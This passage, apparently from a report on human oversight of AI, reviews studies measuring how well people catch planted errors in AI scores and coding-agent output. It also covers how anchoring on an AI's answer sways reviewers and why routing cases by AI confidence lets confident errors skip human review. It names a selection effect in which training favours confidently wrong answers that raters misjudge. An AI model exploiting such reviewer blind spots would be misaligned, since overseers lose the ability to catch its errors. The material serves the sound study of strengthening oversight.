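Dong and colleagues planted errors in their teaching video study by changing some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores. They caught 44% of the 26 planted errors, meaning that they rated their agreement with the altered score at 1 or 2 out of 5. They also rejected 10% of the AI's correct scores. Larger errors were easier to catch:

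| Size of the change | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Two points | 29% |
| Three points | 41% |
| Four points | 55% |

The true catch rate on such errors may be lower. The researchers planted 34 errors but dropped eight because the experts' own scores were inconclusive or because checking the error required knowledge from outside the video. That was a fair way to ensure the planted errors were real, but it removed some of the hardest ones.

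Experts changed their own scores in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, hardly more than the 17% when the AI's score was correct. Dong and colleagues point out that people often recognise a bad AI judgement without revising anything. This did little harm in the study because the experts had scored the videos before they saw the AI's scores, and someone who spots a false AI score has no reason to change their own. Where an AI's work goes ahead unless a reviewer objects, a reviewer who noticed an error but changed nothing would let it through.

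A study of people overseeing a coding agent shows how much catch rates can vary between planted errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python tasks each. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect that passed the automatic checks. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%, but the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. An audit that used only one of these tasks could have suggested that the same people miss nearly all silent defects or that they catch most of them.

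In 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners caught 17% of the silent defects, and advanced programmers caught 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants saw the results for their first three solutions before starting the other three. Their catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Planted errors with feedback may improve checking as well as measure it, as practice bursts did in the letter searches. However, ordinary practice could also explain the rise here.

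In two other tasks, the automatic checks failed visibly. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after such a failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If this difference is real, a visible failure makes people more careful for one task at most. However, the 11 cases came from six people, and over the whole study Dissanayake and colleagues found nearly the same catch rate before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%).

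Planted errors must also be real errors, or the audit will count good judgement as a miss. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can find flaws inserted into machine learning experiments, describes a useful way to check this. A reviewer sees the original and altered designs side by side and picks the sounder one. The reviewer then learns what the flaw was and decides whether it was fair and consequential. This lets reviewers confirm flaws they failed to spot.

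The best errors to plant may be old ones that reviewers once approved and that were discovered later. The breast clinic experiment similarly used cancers that had been missed at first and found later. Because these errors have already got past someone, they should resemble errors selected to evade detection more closely than invented ones do, although they exclude any that nobody has discovered.

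### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who has already reached a conclusion can compare it with the AI's answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that people agree with an AI's decision more readily when they see it before forming their own. It also warns that people who leave the work to an AI gradually lose the skills they need to check it. Having reviewers do some of the work before they see the AI's answer would help with both problems.

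In the running example, having the reviewer judge before seeing the critic's marks can prevent the harm in the last row of the critic table, where the reviewer relaxes because the critic has marked nothing. It can't raise the catch rate on hard errors above the 20% that the reviewer catches alone. Blinded second reading has the same limit, because hiding the first reader's decision doesn't make cancers easier to see.

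Making a quick first guess seems to offer little protection against being swayed by a wrong AI answer. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants stated how likely each answer was before they saw GPT-4's. After reading GPT-4's answer and researching the question, they moved towards that answer even when it was wrong. The research itself made them more confident in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, because people may have become surer of GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. The pattern remained when later participants could earn $15 for each correct answer.

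Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as the people who had seen the answers. The two best scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and the two worst scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison. But if people who work independently are equally accurate and make different mistakes from the AI, their answers are a more useful check than those of people who have seen the AI's answers.

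The experts in Dong's study watched and scored every video before seeing the AI's scores, so their initial scores were more than guesses. That may be why few of them moved towards a planted error, but this explanation is untested because no group scored the videos with the AI's scores visible from the start.

Hiding the AI's answer may not be enough if the reviewer can guess it. A reviewer deciding whether a model is safe knows that the model will probably claim to be safe and that its developers hope it is. Recchia and colleagues warn that this expectation could bias the reviewer before the review begins.

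### Assigning each case to a person or an AI

The last option is to divide the cases between the AI and a person, as Agarwal and colleagues recommended for most chest X-rays. The AI handles the cases in which it is confident, and a person who does not see its answer handles the rest. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), for example, people handled 280 fact-checking cases in which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower.

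People sometimes divide the cases this way without being told to. In an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could consult an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when they talked to the AI for more than one turn. Recchia's team suspects that the successful participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the AI's. This strategy works only while people know things that the AI doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

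Shi and colleagues measured how much accuracy could be gained by assigning each question to either the AI or humans. Sonnet answered 65.3% of their questions correctly, and unassisted panels correctly answered another 12.7% that it got wrong, so perfect assignment would have reached 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human–AI pairing, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better partner working alone, even when the best assignment rule for each combination was chosen after seeing the test results.

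The difficulty is knowing when the AI is wrong. In random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer from Sonnet, its stated confidence was higher for the correct answer 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Many of the AI's errors are therefore confident ones that would never reach a person.

The reviewer's confidence is not a dependable guide either. After the debates in the trial by Carro and colleagues, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. But the programmers overseeing the coding agent were about as confident when they missed a silent defect as when they fixed one. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better sign. Among the 16 who caught one silent defect and missed the other, the average thoroughness rating was 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the defect they caught.

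Selection could make assigning cases by confidence even riskier. If raters approve confident wrong answers more readily than hesitant ones, training will favour confident answers in the cases that people misjudge, and the assignment rule will send those cases to the AI alone. Giving a random sample of the AI's confident cases to people who cannot see its answers would reveal some of these errors. In the example, a person working alone would catch only a fifth of the hard errors, so finding few errors in the sample would be weak evidence that it contained few.
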